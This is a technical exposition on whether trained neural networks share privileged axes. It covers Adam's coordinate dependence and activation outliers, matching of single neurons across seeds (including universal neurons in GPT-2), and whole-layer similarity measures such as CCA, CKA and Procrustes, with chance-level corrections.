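In the 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was far above 3 across the layers. After a random rotation of the same activations, it was almost exactly 3.

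### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

The outliers remained when Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm, which was an obvious possible cause because it is the only step in the forward pass that depends on the axes. They used a version of RMSNorm that has one learned scale instead of a gain for each coordinate, and therefore commutes with every rotation. The new model performed as well as the original, and its activations had slightly heavier tails if anything.

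Rounding was another possible cause. Computers typically store activations with 16 or 32 bits, and adding a small number to a much larger one loses some of the small number's digits. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that a network might therefore benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. With the modified normalisation, Elhage and colleagues could rotate the whole trained model, as in the proof above, to see whether rounding made a difference. On average, the rotations raised the loss from about 3.02 by much less than the difference between two seeds.

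Rounding might still affect the gradients during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in:

- In the **shared-rotation** model, every layer applied the same rotation when it read from the stream and the reverse rotation when it wrote back. All the layers still computed in one common set of axes, but the stream between them used a different set.
- In the **independent-rotations** model, every read and every write had its own rotation, so no layer shared its axes with the stream or with any other layer.

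Neither change limits the functions a transformer can compute, because each rotation sits next to a weight matrix that can absorb it. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the baseline. A transformer therefore doesn't need its usual axes to train well. In Oskin's later experiments, 25 training runs with 13 different rotations inserted partway through the network also all reached the same quality.

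In both of the 2023 models, the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. But in the shared-rotation model, the outliers reappeared just before the feed-forward layers, after the rotation into the axes in which those layers compute. The tails there were about as heavy as in the baseline. In the independent-rotations model, only small tails appeared at the same point, mostly in early layers.

The outliers therefore follow the axes of the weight matrices, and they become large only when many layers share those axes. Forcing the model to work in several unrelated bases did not hurt its performance, as it should have if rounding were the cause. The remaining candidate was the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

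### Why Adam depends on the axes

Almost all large language models of that period were trained with Adam or a close variant.

 For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and it changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) simply moves each weight in proportion to its gradient.

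On the first step, Adam corrects for having started both averages at zero, so m equals the gradient and √v equals its absolute value. Every weight then moves by about η, however large or small its gradient is. If two weights have gradient (3, 1), then, leaving out η and the minus sign, SGD takes the step (3, 1) and Adam takes the step (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45°, using the matrix from the ReLU example, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again takes the step (1, 1). Rotated back to the original axes, Adam's step is (1.41, 0), so the second weight doesn't move. SGD's step rotates back to (3, 1), the same step it took before.

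*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) states the general result that rotating the parameters before training rotates SGD's path without otherwise changing it, but the same is not true of Adam. Reordering the weights only reorders the coordinates of Adam's path, because Adam keeps separate averages for each weight. Flipping a weight's sign only flips the sign of that coordinate, because Adam scales each step using squared gradients, which are the same for either sign.

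*Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves that these are the only exceptions, and Adam's first step is enough to see why. Take a gradient of size t along one axis, and let u be the corresponding column of an orthogonal matrix U. In the original axes, Adam's step has size t/(t + ε). In the new axes, the gradient is tu, and Adam turns its entry tuᵢ into tuᵢ/(t|uᵢ| + ε). For the two steps to agree, this must equal tuᵢ/(t + ε), so every nonzero uᵢ must be 1 or −1. Since u has length 1, it has exactly one nonzero entry. The same holds for every column, so U is a signed permutation, which is a permutation matrix in which some of the 1s may be −1.

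This affects where training ends, for the same reason that the order of hidden units is arbitrary. With Gaussian initialisation, every rotated copy of the starting weights is equally likely. If the architecture and the optimiser both respect rotations, every orientation of the residual stream is therefore equally likely at the end of training, and a large feature is no more likely to lie along a coordinate than along any other direction. With Adam, every order and sign of the coordinates is still equally likely, but training can favour the coordinates over other directions.

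In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only in a rotation of each attention head's queries and keys. Under gradient descent, each pair continued to compute the same function, apart from rounding error. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention scores had a relative difference of 56%.

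This evidence does not prove that Adam causes the outliers. Elhage and colleagues identified Adam by ruling out other explanations, but they did not train a model with a different optimiser, and they acknowledged that some unidentified mechanism might also contribute.

### Training without Adam's axes

A later small-scale replication compared two optimisers on a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on short children's stories. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. It stayed near 0 with SGD and momentum, whose updates don't depend on the choice of axes. Undertraining doesn't explain the difference, because the SGD run continued until it reached the same loss, which took about 16 times as many steps. But this was one very small model, and SGD also lacks adaptive step sizes, so the comparison doesn't show whether the high kurtosis comes from adapting the step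 size at all or from adapting it separately for each coordinate.

An optimiser called SOAP does separate them. It runs Adam in axes computed from the gradients rather than in the axes of the stored weights. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, write the update of such optimisers, in simplified form, as

ΔW = −η R f(RᵀG)

where G is the gradient of a weight matrix, the columns of R are the eigenvectors of GGᵀ, and f is Adam or a similar rule. If the stream rotates by Q, the gradient of a matrix that writes to it becomes QG, and the eigenvectors become QR. The update is then −η QR f(RᵀQᵀQG), which is just the old update multiplied by Q. The method still adapts its step sizes, but it has no preference for the stored axes.

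In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) compared SOAP with AdamW, a common version of Adam, on language models with 125 million parameters. They measured a different kurtosis, based on each coordinate's typical size over many inputs, with a minimum of 1. At the same learning rate and ε, this kurtosis averaged 61.4 across layers with AdamW and 5.1 with SOAP. The SOAP model also predicted text slightly better. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) describes the same contrast in image-compression networks, where Adam isolates outliers and SOAP spreads the variance across directions.

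But Adam doesn't produce the largest outliers on its own. When He and colleagues removed the normalisation layers and made other changes to keep training stable, AdamW produced far smaller outliers. At 7 billion parameters, the kurtosis peaked below 10, compared with over 600 in the standard design. They attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between normalisation and Adam's separate step sizes. This is compatible with the 2023 finding that outliers survive a rotation-symmetric normalisation, which can't favour any coordinate itself but may amplify a preference that comes from the optimiser.

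If this explanation is right, outlier coordinates may become less common as training methods change. Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of an update matrix to 1, and Singh classes it among the optimisers whose updates don't depend on how the axes are rotated. Gong and colleagues report that their rotated optimiser trains language models 1.3 to 1.35 times as fast as AdamW. But they note that developers who use such methods often keep an Adam-style rule for the token vectors and the output layer. Both connect directly to the residual stream, so training them this way could still give it preferred axes.

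### What Adam predicts about two seeds

The outliers occur in only 2–5% of the coordinates in the 2023 model. De Varda and colleagues examined all the coordinates in 12 language models from six families. They paired each coordinate of one model with the best-correlated coordinate of another on some sentences, then measured the correlation on different sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. Single coordinates also tracked linguistic features slightly better than random directions did, with an advantage ranging from 0.018 for syntax to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly a word evokes each sense.

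A rotation chosen to maximise the match did much better than either the original axes or random ones, so the paper calls the original axes "partially canonical". In small models from the Pythia family, the advantage of the original axes over random ones was 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 at the end. The paper suggests, but does not test, that because Adam treats each output weight separately, a few feed-forward neurons might dominate a residual coordinate, which would then respond to similar inputs.

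Small as these effects are, Adam's symmetry leads to a much stronger prediction if we suppose that it fixes the axes completely. Every signal in the stream would then have a coordinate of its own, and only its position and sign would be left to chance. For two seeds that learn the same signals, the stream vectors for the same token would satisfy

x_B ≈ S x_A

where S is a signed permutation. The same S would have to work at every depth, because all the layers share one stream. In a model that keeps its LayerNorm, S has even less freedom. Flipping the sign of a single coordinate changes the mean, so only reorderings, with or without a sign flip of the whole vector, are exact symmetries.

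This is easy to check on a pair of trained models. If we compare coordinates across the two models and count strong negative correlations as matches, nearly every coordinate should have a partner. Fitting a general rotation instead should improve the match very little. For two models trained with SGD, a general rotation should do far better than matching individual coordinates.

The prediction requires Adam to fix all the axes and both networks to divide up the information in the same way. Adam might align the signals of both networks with coordinates while the networks still divide up the information differently, just as a stereo recording can be stored as left and right channels or as their sum and difference. Adam might also fix only some of the axes, such as 60 of 1,280 coordinates. The two streams could then match by a signed permutation on those 60 and by an arbitrary rotation on the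 other 1,220.

At the other extreme, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers with the same architecture compute the same function up to a general rotation of the stream. Comparisons of independently trained models can distinguish these possibilities. The result determines whether a method for merging two transformers can just reorder the stream's coordinates or has to rotate them.

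## Matching single neurons across networks

Rotation is not a symmetry of a layer with an elementwise nonlinearity. If two networks learned exactly the same hidden units, their layers would therefore differ only in the order of the units and, with ReLU, in their scale. Computing the correlation between every unit in one network and every unit in the other should find every neuron that recurs across seeds, because correlation does not depend on scale and comparing all pairs makes the order irrelevant.

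### Best matches and one-to-one assignments

Both networks process the same m inputs, which gives two activation tables, X_A and X_B. Subtract each column's mean and divide the column by its length. The product

C = X_Aᵀ X_B

then contains all the correlations at once: C_ij is the correlation between unit i of A and unit j of B.

The simplest way to pair the units is to match each unit in A with the unit in B that has the largest entry in its row of C. A one-to-one assignment instead uses every unit in B exactly once and maximises the sum of the chosen correlations. There are n! possible assignments, but standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all.

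The two methods disagree when several units share one counterpart. Suppose the three units of network E carry s₁, s₁ and s₂, and the three units of network F carry s₁, s₂ and s₃, where the signals are uncorrelated. With one row for each unit of E,

C = [1 0 0; 1 0 0; 0 1 0]

Every unit in E has a perfect match in F, so the average score is 1. From F to E, the unit carrying s₃ matches nothing, and the average falls to 2/3. A one-to-one assignment gives 2/3 in both directions, because only one of E's copies of s₁ can be paired with F's s₁ unit and the other must be paired with F's s₃ unit. Best matching is therefore the better test of whether a signal occurs anywhere in the other network, since a one-to-one assignment also requires both networks to have the same number of units carrying it.

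With either method, picking the largest of many correlations inflates the score when there are few inputs. Across m inputs, correlations between unrelated signals have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√m. De Varda and colleagues chose their pairs on about 376 sentences, which gives a standard deviation of 0.05, so the largest of 768 such correlations would typically reach about 0.17 by chance. They removed this inflation by scoring the pairs on other sentences. With millions of tokens, the inflation is negligible.

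### Four image classifiers

Li and colleagues began this line of work with their four image classifiers, which followed the AlexNet design of five convolutional and three fully connected layers. They correlated the activations of units in the same layer of different networks over a whole validation set of photographs. Comparing raw activations would have misled them, because a ReLU unit can have larger incoming weights and smaller outgoing weights without changing what the network computes. In the second layer, for example, a unit that responds to horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in one network, while similar units in two others averaged about 27.

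In the first layer, best-match correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. One-to-one matching gave most units the same partner as best-match. Where the partners differed, the one-to-one correlation was often much lower, as one would expect if the networks use different numbers of units to represent the same subspace. Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which detects nonlinear relationships that correlation can miss. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

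Many units had no good partner, especially in the deeper layers. To find out where their signals had gone, Li and colleagues tried to predict each unit of one network from a weighted sum of the other network's units. They chose the weights W to minimise

‖X_B − X_A W‖² + λ Σ |W_ij|

The second term penalizes every nonzero weight, so a larger λ forces each prediction to rely on fewer units. The table gives the share of units without a match above 0.5 and the average prediction error for three values of λ.

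| Layer | Units | No match above 0.5 | Error, λ = 0 | Error, λ = 10⁻³ | Error, λ = 10⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

In the first two layers, setting λ to 10⁻³ reduced most of the weights to zero and barely changed the error. At the settings Li and colleagues considered a good compromise between sparsity and accuracy, each prediction used an average of 4.7 units in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2. These layers therefore represent some signals in single units and spread others over a few. If accurate predictions had required nearly all the units, the individual units would have been little more than arbitrary axes for a large shared space.

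In the deeper layers, Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the networks had learned different things or the fitting procedure had failed. The conv5 results suggest that the fit failed. A quarter of the units in that layer have a partner with a correlation above 0.5, and predicting each of these units from its partner alone would remove at least a quarter of its variance. Yet the fit without a penalty did no better than the fit with λ = 10⁻¹, a penalty strong enough to ruin the predictions in conv1.

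Li and colleagues also clustered the units of both networks together, which allows many-to-many matches. In one case, four units in one network and three in the other all responded to green objects.

### Five seeds of GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues applied the best-match search to language models. They used five versions each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, with versions of the same size differing only in their random seeds, as well as Pythia-160M, which has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small. They compared each neuron of a reference model with every neuron in every layer of the other models, over 100 million tokens of varied text.

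For two copies of GPT-2 medium this means about 9.7 billion correlations. The activations themselves would come to some 20 trillion numbers, so Gurnee and colleagues processed the text in a stream and kept only running sums. For two neurons with activations x and y on m tokens,

ρ = (Σxy − m x̄ȳ) / √[(Σx² − m x̄²)(Σy² − m ȳ²)]

where x̄ and ȳ are the means. Five sums are enough: those of x, y, x², y² and xy.

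#### The criterion

A neuron can correlate with another network's layer even if that layer's neurons have no special status, because some random mixture of them will resemble it a little. Gurnee and colleagues measured this by multiplying each layer's activations by a matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers, which produces as many random mixtures as there are neurons. They then defined a neuron's excess correlation as

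excess = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

and counted a neuron as universal if its excess was above 0.5. If the best random mixtures reach 0.2, for example, the neuron's best matches must average more than 0.7.

They describe the random mixing as an approximate rotation. A Gaussian matrix doesn't preserve lengths and angles, but this hardly affects the baseline, because the correlation of a mixture depends only on the direction of its row, and each row points in a uniformly random direction, as in a random rotation. The baseline is therefore a fair estimate of how well a neuron would match if the other layer had no privileged axes.

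In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed, or 1.27% (the paper gives 1.23% elsewhere). The rate was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models might have a smaller share of universal neurons, but they leave the question open. Size can't be the whole reason, since Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small but less than a third of its rate. The two models differ in training data, position encoding and dropout, a technique that randomly zeroes activations during training.

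#### What the universal neurons do

The universal neurons also had unusually large weights and strongly negative biases, so they were inactive on most tokens and occasionally very active. For the other neurons, the weighted sum entering the nonlinearity was roughly Gaussian, with a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3.

To sort the universal neurons into families, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests, each of which labels every token yes or no, for instance according to whether it contains a digit. They scored a test by the share of the neuron's variance that the labels explain:

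1 − [(1 − β) Var(v | no) + β Var(v | yes)] / Var(v)

Here v is the neuron's activation and β is the share of tokens labelled yes. The score is 1 if the label determines the activation completely.

The largest family is unigram neurons, which respond almost exclusively to one word or word piece. Most are in the first two layers. Some respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it; 18 of the 26 letters have such a neuron. Other neurons respond to a feature of the previous token, such as whether it contains a comma, or to the current token's position in the text. Others respond to grammatical properties, such as plurals and negation, or to topics, such as medicine or places in Canada.

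Gurnee and colleagues also classified neurons by how their outgoing weights affect the model's predictions. Some raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others lower it. In all five seeds of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise probabilities become common from about the middle of the network, and neurons that lower them predominate near the end. This pattern describes whole layers, so two networks could have the same proportions of each type at every depth and still have few neurons that match one to one.

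One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has large outgoing weights but almost no direct effect on any token's score. It seems to act through the final LayerNorm. When Gurnee and colleagues increased its activation, the residual stream vector grew longer, so the normalisation shrank its other contents. The model's predictions became less confident, but their ranking changed little.

### Universal neurons during training

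*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* applied nearly the same criterion to five seeds of GPT-2 small at 25%, 50% and 75% of training. Its rates are not directly comparable with the 4.16% above because it tested each pair of models separately, instead of averaging the excess over four models, and used 5 million tokens. The table shows the percentage of neurons that passed at each of three thresholds.

| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
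|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the convergence had happened by the first checkpoint. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The middle layers changed most, while the last two layers kept more than 90% of their universal neurons.

The study also set the outputs of the universal neurons to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. This raised the loss much more than zeroing other neurons did, and the universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. However, universal neurons tend to have large weights, so removing them would do more damage than removing average neurons whether or not other networks shared them.

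The same paper makes a stronger claim, reporting that zeroing all the non-universal neurons changed the predictions very little. This needs replication, because it would mean GPT-2 small makes nearly the same predictions without roughly 94% of its feed-forward neurons. The result would be unremarkable if only as many non-universal neurons were zeroed as there are universal ones, but the paper describes zeroing all of them.

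### Soft matching

One-to-one assignments require two layers of equal size. Best matching works for layers of different sizes, but it favours large layers, which are more likely to contain a match for any given unit. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, give an example with two three-unit layers, X and Y, that have nothing in common, and a six-unit layer, Z, that contains a copy of each. Best matching scores X and Y at 1 against Z, but at 0 against each other.

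Their alternative gives every layer the same total weight. Each of the n_A units in one layer has a weight of 1/n_A to distribute among partners, and each of the n_B units in the other has room for 1/n_B. A table P of nonnegative numbers, whose rows sum to 1/n_A and whose columns sum to 1/n_B, records who gets what. The soft matching score is the best total correlation:

s = max over P of Σ P_ij C_ij

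In the example, each unit of X has a weight of 1/3, but its copy in Z can receive only 1/6. The remaining 1/6 must go to units uncorrelated with it, so the score of X against Z is 0.5.

For layers of equal size, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one assignment. This is because the allowed tables form a convex shape whose corners are the permutation matrices divided by n, and a linear function such as s always reaches its maximum at a corner. Soft matching therefore gives a score of 1 to network C, the reordered copy of A, and 0.71 to network B, the rotated copy.

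There is also a distance version, which equals √(2 − 2s) for columns with mean 0 and length 1. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so two layers close to a third can't be arbitrarily far from each other.

### The rotated-axes test

Khosla and Williams used the score to test whether trained networks converge on the same axes or only on the same space. They rotated the activations of only one network. If single neurons correspond across networks, the rotation should lower the score. If the axes are arbitrary, it should make no difference, because it replaces one arbitrary set of axes with another.

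To vary the rotation smoothly, they drew a random rotation Q and applied its fractional power Q^α, which is no rotation at α = 0 and the full Q at α = 1. The span of the layer and the distances between inputs don't change with α, so a measure that ignores rotation would give the same value for every α.

In small image classifiers, the score fell steadily as α increased, in both early and late layers. This happened for two seeds of the same architecture, for two different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16), and for networks trained on different image datasets. The units of these networks therefore agree better than arbitrary directions in the same spaces would. If the activations are taken after the ReLU, part of the fall might come from the ReLU and not from learning. Those activations are never negative and often zero, while rotated activations can be negative and are rarely zero, and signals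 with similar distributions can reach higher correlations. Running the same test on untrained networks would show how large that part is.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They found consistent axes between individuals, between artificial networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. They also report that the privileged axes have practical benefits, including needing fewer active neurons.

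De Varda and colleagues report that the original axes of convolutional networks come much closer to the best possible rotation than those of a language model's residual stream. Even two Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds had an average correlation of just 0.30 in the residual stream, and a random rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for models from different families. These figures don't measure agreement between feed-forward neurons.

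*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that the correspondence between networks disappears at the level of single neurons, although some networks' weights can be averaged after reordering their units, which suggests that the units correspond. The finding need not contradict the rotation experiments, which show only that neurons match better than random directions. For example, an average advantage of 0.02 could come from 4% of the units having an advantage of 0.5 and the rest having none.

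### Why most neurons have no match

About 95–99% of the neurons in the GPT-2 and Pythia models failed Gurnee and colleagues' test for a matching neuron in other networks. Differences in neuron order can't explain this, because the search allowed any order. Rotation symmetry can't explain it either, because feed-forward layers have none.

The threshold accounts for some of the failures. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 raised the share of universal neurons at the last checkpoint from 2.4% to 11.3%, roughly doubling it with each step of 0.1. No obvious gap separates universal neurons from the rest, so a figure such as 5% depends heavily on the threshold. A neuron that fails can also still share much with its best match. If two neurons each get half of their variance from a common signal and half from unrelated ones, their correlation is 0.5. Even at the lowest threshold,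 though, nearly nine in ten neurons failed.

#### Neurons that mix features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, and two networks could learn the same features but combine them differently. Suppose every neuron adds up k unrelated features of equal strength. Two neurons that share j of them have a correlation of j/k, so if k is 10, neurons with five features in common have a correlation of only 0.5. Few neurons would match, even though both networks had learned the same features.

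The Gaussian inputs of the non-universal neurons fit this account, because sums of many independent signals tend towards a Gaussian. But a neuron that responded to a random direction of the stream would have much the same inputs. A better test is to separate the features before matching them. This can be done roughly with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* cites a 2025 study by Lan and colleagues that found significant alignment between such features across language models. If most of the disagreement between neurons came from the features themselves, separating them shouldn't improve the match.

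#### Features spread over several neurons

A network may also compute one feature several times. If each copy is the feature plus an independent error, both with variance 1, then a copy in one network and a copy in another have a correlation of only 0.5. If each network has four copies, averaging them cuts the variance of the error to a quarter, so the two networks' averages have a correlation of 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8.

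GPT-2 medium has many neurons that look like copies of each other, including 105 that respond to the token marking the beginning of a text. But Gurnee and colleagues found few neurons with nearly identical weights, which they took as support for two explanations. The apparent copies may each mix several features, sharing the common ones but not the rare ones, or they may all represent the same feature, with independent errors that cancel when later layers add their outputs.

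Predicting a neuron from several neurons in the other network can reveal that its signal is spread across them, as it did in the first two layers of the image classifiers. If a few neurons together predict it well but no single neuron does, the signal is spread over a small group. If only a dense combination predicts it well, the signal is present but mixed across much of the layer.

#### Features that only one network learned

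If no weighted sum of the units in a layer of the other network predicts a neuron's activation on new inputs, that layer doesn't carry the neuron's signal in linear form. Li and colleagues thought that some of the poorly matched filters in their networks detect rare features that not every network learns. Their sparse predictions support this only weakly, because the fits were least reliable in the layers with the most unmatched units.

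In the GPT-2 results, a neuron that has no counterpart in one of the four other models usually has none in the other three. Gurnee and colleagues compared each neuron's best correlation in the best-matching model with its best correlation in the worst-matching one, and the difference averaged only 0.049. The difference would be larger if every seed picked a random selection from a common stock of features and gave each one its own neuron, because many neurons would then match well in some models and badly in others. The signal of a neuron without counterparts is either a combination peculiar to its own network or a feature that very few seeds learn.

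The combination is the better supported of the two explanations, because the autoencoder results indicate that language models share features that individual neurons obscure. It is still uncertain how much of the mismatch this explains, because Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons only in pairs. They therefore couldn't tell whether the other network lacked a signal or had mixed it across its layer.

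## Comparing whole activation spaces

Researchers compare layers as whole spaces to find out whether a network lacks a signal or spreads it over many units. They use measures that give the same score however the units are mixed, commonly canonical correlation analysis, centered kernel alignment and Procrustes distance. All three score a rotated copy of a layer as matching the original, but under some conditions they also score layers that have little in common as very similar.

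### Three measures and what they ignore

Let X_A and X_B be the activation tables of two layers for the same m inputs, with one column per unit and each column's mean subtracted.

**Canonical correlation analysis** (CCA) finds the weighted sum of A's units and the weighted sum of B's units that correlate most strongly with each other. It then finds the best pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until the smaller layer, with n units, has no directions left. The result is a list of canonical correlations, ρ₁ to ρ_n. To compute them, replace X_A with a table Q_A that has the same span but whose columns are uncorrelated and have length 1, and do the same for X_B. The average squared canonical correlation is then

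R²_CCA = (1/n) Σ ρᵢ² = ‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖_F² / n

where ‖·‖_F² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Only the two spans matter here, so multiplying either table by any invertible matrix leaves the score unchanged.

**Centered kernel alignment** (CKA) compares how the two networks arrange the inputs. The m × m table X_A X_Aᵀ holds the dot product of A's responses to every pair of inputs, and X_B X_Bᵀ does the same for B. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity of these two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare networks and showed that it can also be computed from the units:

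CKA = ‖X_AᵀX_B‖_F² / (‖X_AᵀX_A‖_F ‖X_BᵀX_B‖_F)

If Q is a rotation, then (X_A Q)(X_A Q)ᵀ = X_A QQᵀX_Aᵀ = X_A X_Aᵀ, so rotating the activations doesn't change CKA. Scaling them uniformly doesn't change it either, because the scale factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Stretching one direction more than another does change the score.

**Procrustes distance** is the distance that remains after the best possible rotation:

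d = min over Q of ‖X_A − X_B Q‖_F

Expanding the square gives

‖X_A − X_B Q‖_F² = ‖X_A‖_F² + ‖X_B‖_F² − 2 tr(X_AᵀX_B Q)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q. Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ is a diagonal matrix of nonnegative numbers, the singular values. For X_AᵀX_B, the trace is largest at Q = VUᵀ, where it equals the sum of the singular values. Fitting the rotation therefore takes one standard matrix decomposition and no search.

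Khosla and Williams first rescale both tables so that ‖X‖_F = 1, so uniform scaling doesn't affect the distance either. The quantity 1 − d²/2, called the Procrustes similarity here, then runs from 0 for unrelated layers to 1 for rotated copies. If Q can only be a permutation, the same formula gives the one-to-one matching distance between neurons. Permutations are a subset of rotations, so the Procrustes distance is never larger than the matching distance.

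The four two-unit networks from the opening example show what this buys.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | A and B (rotated) | A and C (reordered) | A and D (half shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared canonical correlation | Any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation and uniform scaling | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Procrustes similarity | Rotation and, after rescaling, uniform scaling | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

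B and D both scored 0.71 on best-match correlation. All three measures in the table distinguish B from D, but none distinguishes B from C, so a perfect score on them doesn't show whether any single unit has a counterpart.

#### A random rotation in 512 dimensions

In wider layers, neuron matching and whole-space comparison can disagree almost completely. Suppose a layer has 512 uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, and a second network holds the same signals after a random rotation Q, so that X_B = X_A Q. The correlation between coordinate i of A and coordinate j of B is Q_ij. Each row of Q is a random unit vector, so its entries are roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044. The largest of the 512 entries in a row, ignoring signs, is typically about 3.2 standard deviations from zero, which is a correlation of only about 0.14.

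The best match for a coordinate therefore has a correlation of about 0.14 and accounts for 2% of its variance, but CKA, the Procrustes similarity and every canonical correlation are exactly 1.

#### Which changes should a measure ignore?

Kornblith and colleagues argue that CCA ignores too much. It ignores any invertible linear map of the activations, which the next layer could undo, but training does not treat all such maps alike. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which a layer's inputs vary most, so stretching one layer's activations changes what the next layer learns. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained from different seeds had similar directions of largest variance, and CCA discards that information. By contrast, a fixed rotation of the activations doesn't affect the distribution of training runs if the starting weights are Gaussian. This holds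 for gradient descent but not for Adam, whose updates depend on the axes. For a network trained with Adam, a measure that ignores rotation may therefore discard information that training left in the coordinates.

Their main experiment used ten convolutional networks that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer of another and checked whether it was at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the five versions of CCA. In transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every measure did reasonably well. However, the test checks whether a measure can tell layers apart, which it can do using a small part of what each layer contains.

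### Too few inputs

Similarity measures that don't change under invertible linear maps stop working when layers have at least as many units as there are inputs. Such layers generally all have the same span, so any two match perfectly, even a trained layer and a table of random numbers. Kornblith and colleagues prove this for every such measure and note that some convolutional layers have more units than their training sets have images.

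The scores rise well before that point. For two unrelated layers with n units each, compared on m inputs, the average squared canonical correlation is about n/(m − 1), because projecting a fixed vector onto a random n-dimensional subspace preserves that share of its squared length on average. With 512 units each, unrelated layers score 0.50 on 1,024 inputs and less than 0.01 on 65,536.

CKA has a similar problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that even when two layers are independent, the squared covariances between their units add up to n_A n_B/(m − 1) on average, if every unit has variance 1 and the units within each layer are uncorrelated. Dividing by the terms in CKA's denominator gives a chance score of about n/(m + n) for Gaussian activations, where n is the number of units in each layer and m is the number of inputs. That is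 0.33 for 512 units and 1,024 inputs, and 0.89 when there are eight times as many units as inputs. Real layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers the chance score, but wider layers still tend to look more alike just because they are wider. Procrustes distance has the same problem. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best score, which makes the problem worse by giving deeper networks more chances at a high score.

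#### Correcting for chance

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses the bias in CKA with an analytic correction. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure that works for any measure and gives closely matching results for CKA:

- Shuffle the rows of X_B, so that each of A's responses is paired with B's response to some other input, and compute the score again.
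- Repeat this many times (200 in their synthetic tests) and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed.
- Replace the original score s by (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or by 0 if s is below τ.

For example, if the raw score is 0.50 and τ is 0.34, the corrected score is 0.24. When the final figure is the best score over many pairs of layers, the method applies each shuffle to all of B's layers and takes the best score, so that the threshold accounts for selecting the best pair.

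Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that as models grow, their representations converge even when some process images and others text. They compared vision models with language models in 204 pairings, using 1,024 captioned images. The correction lowered the correlation of linear CKA with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and that of Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure of how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. The researchers conclude that models become more similar in which inputs they place close together, but find little evidence that the overall geometry converges.

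The correction tests whether two layers are more alike than unrelated layers would be. Two networks trained on the same data from different seeds will almost always pass, since both respond systematically to the same inputs. For such pairs, it matters more how much of each layer the agreement covers, which shuffling rows doesn't measure.

### A few strong directions

A CKA near 1 can come from a small part of a layer. Let λᵢ be the variance of A along its i-th principal direction (the perpendicular directions in which a layer varies most, second most, and so on), let uᵢ be the pattern of activation along it across the inputs, scaled to length 1, and let κⱼ and vⱼ be the same for B. Up to a constant that cancels, Kornblith and colleagues rewrite the formula as

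CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ κⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σκⱼ²)

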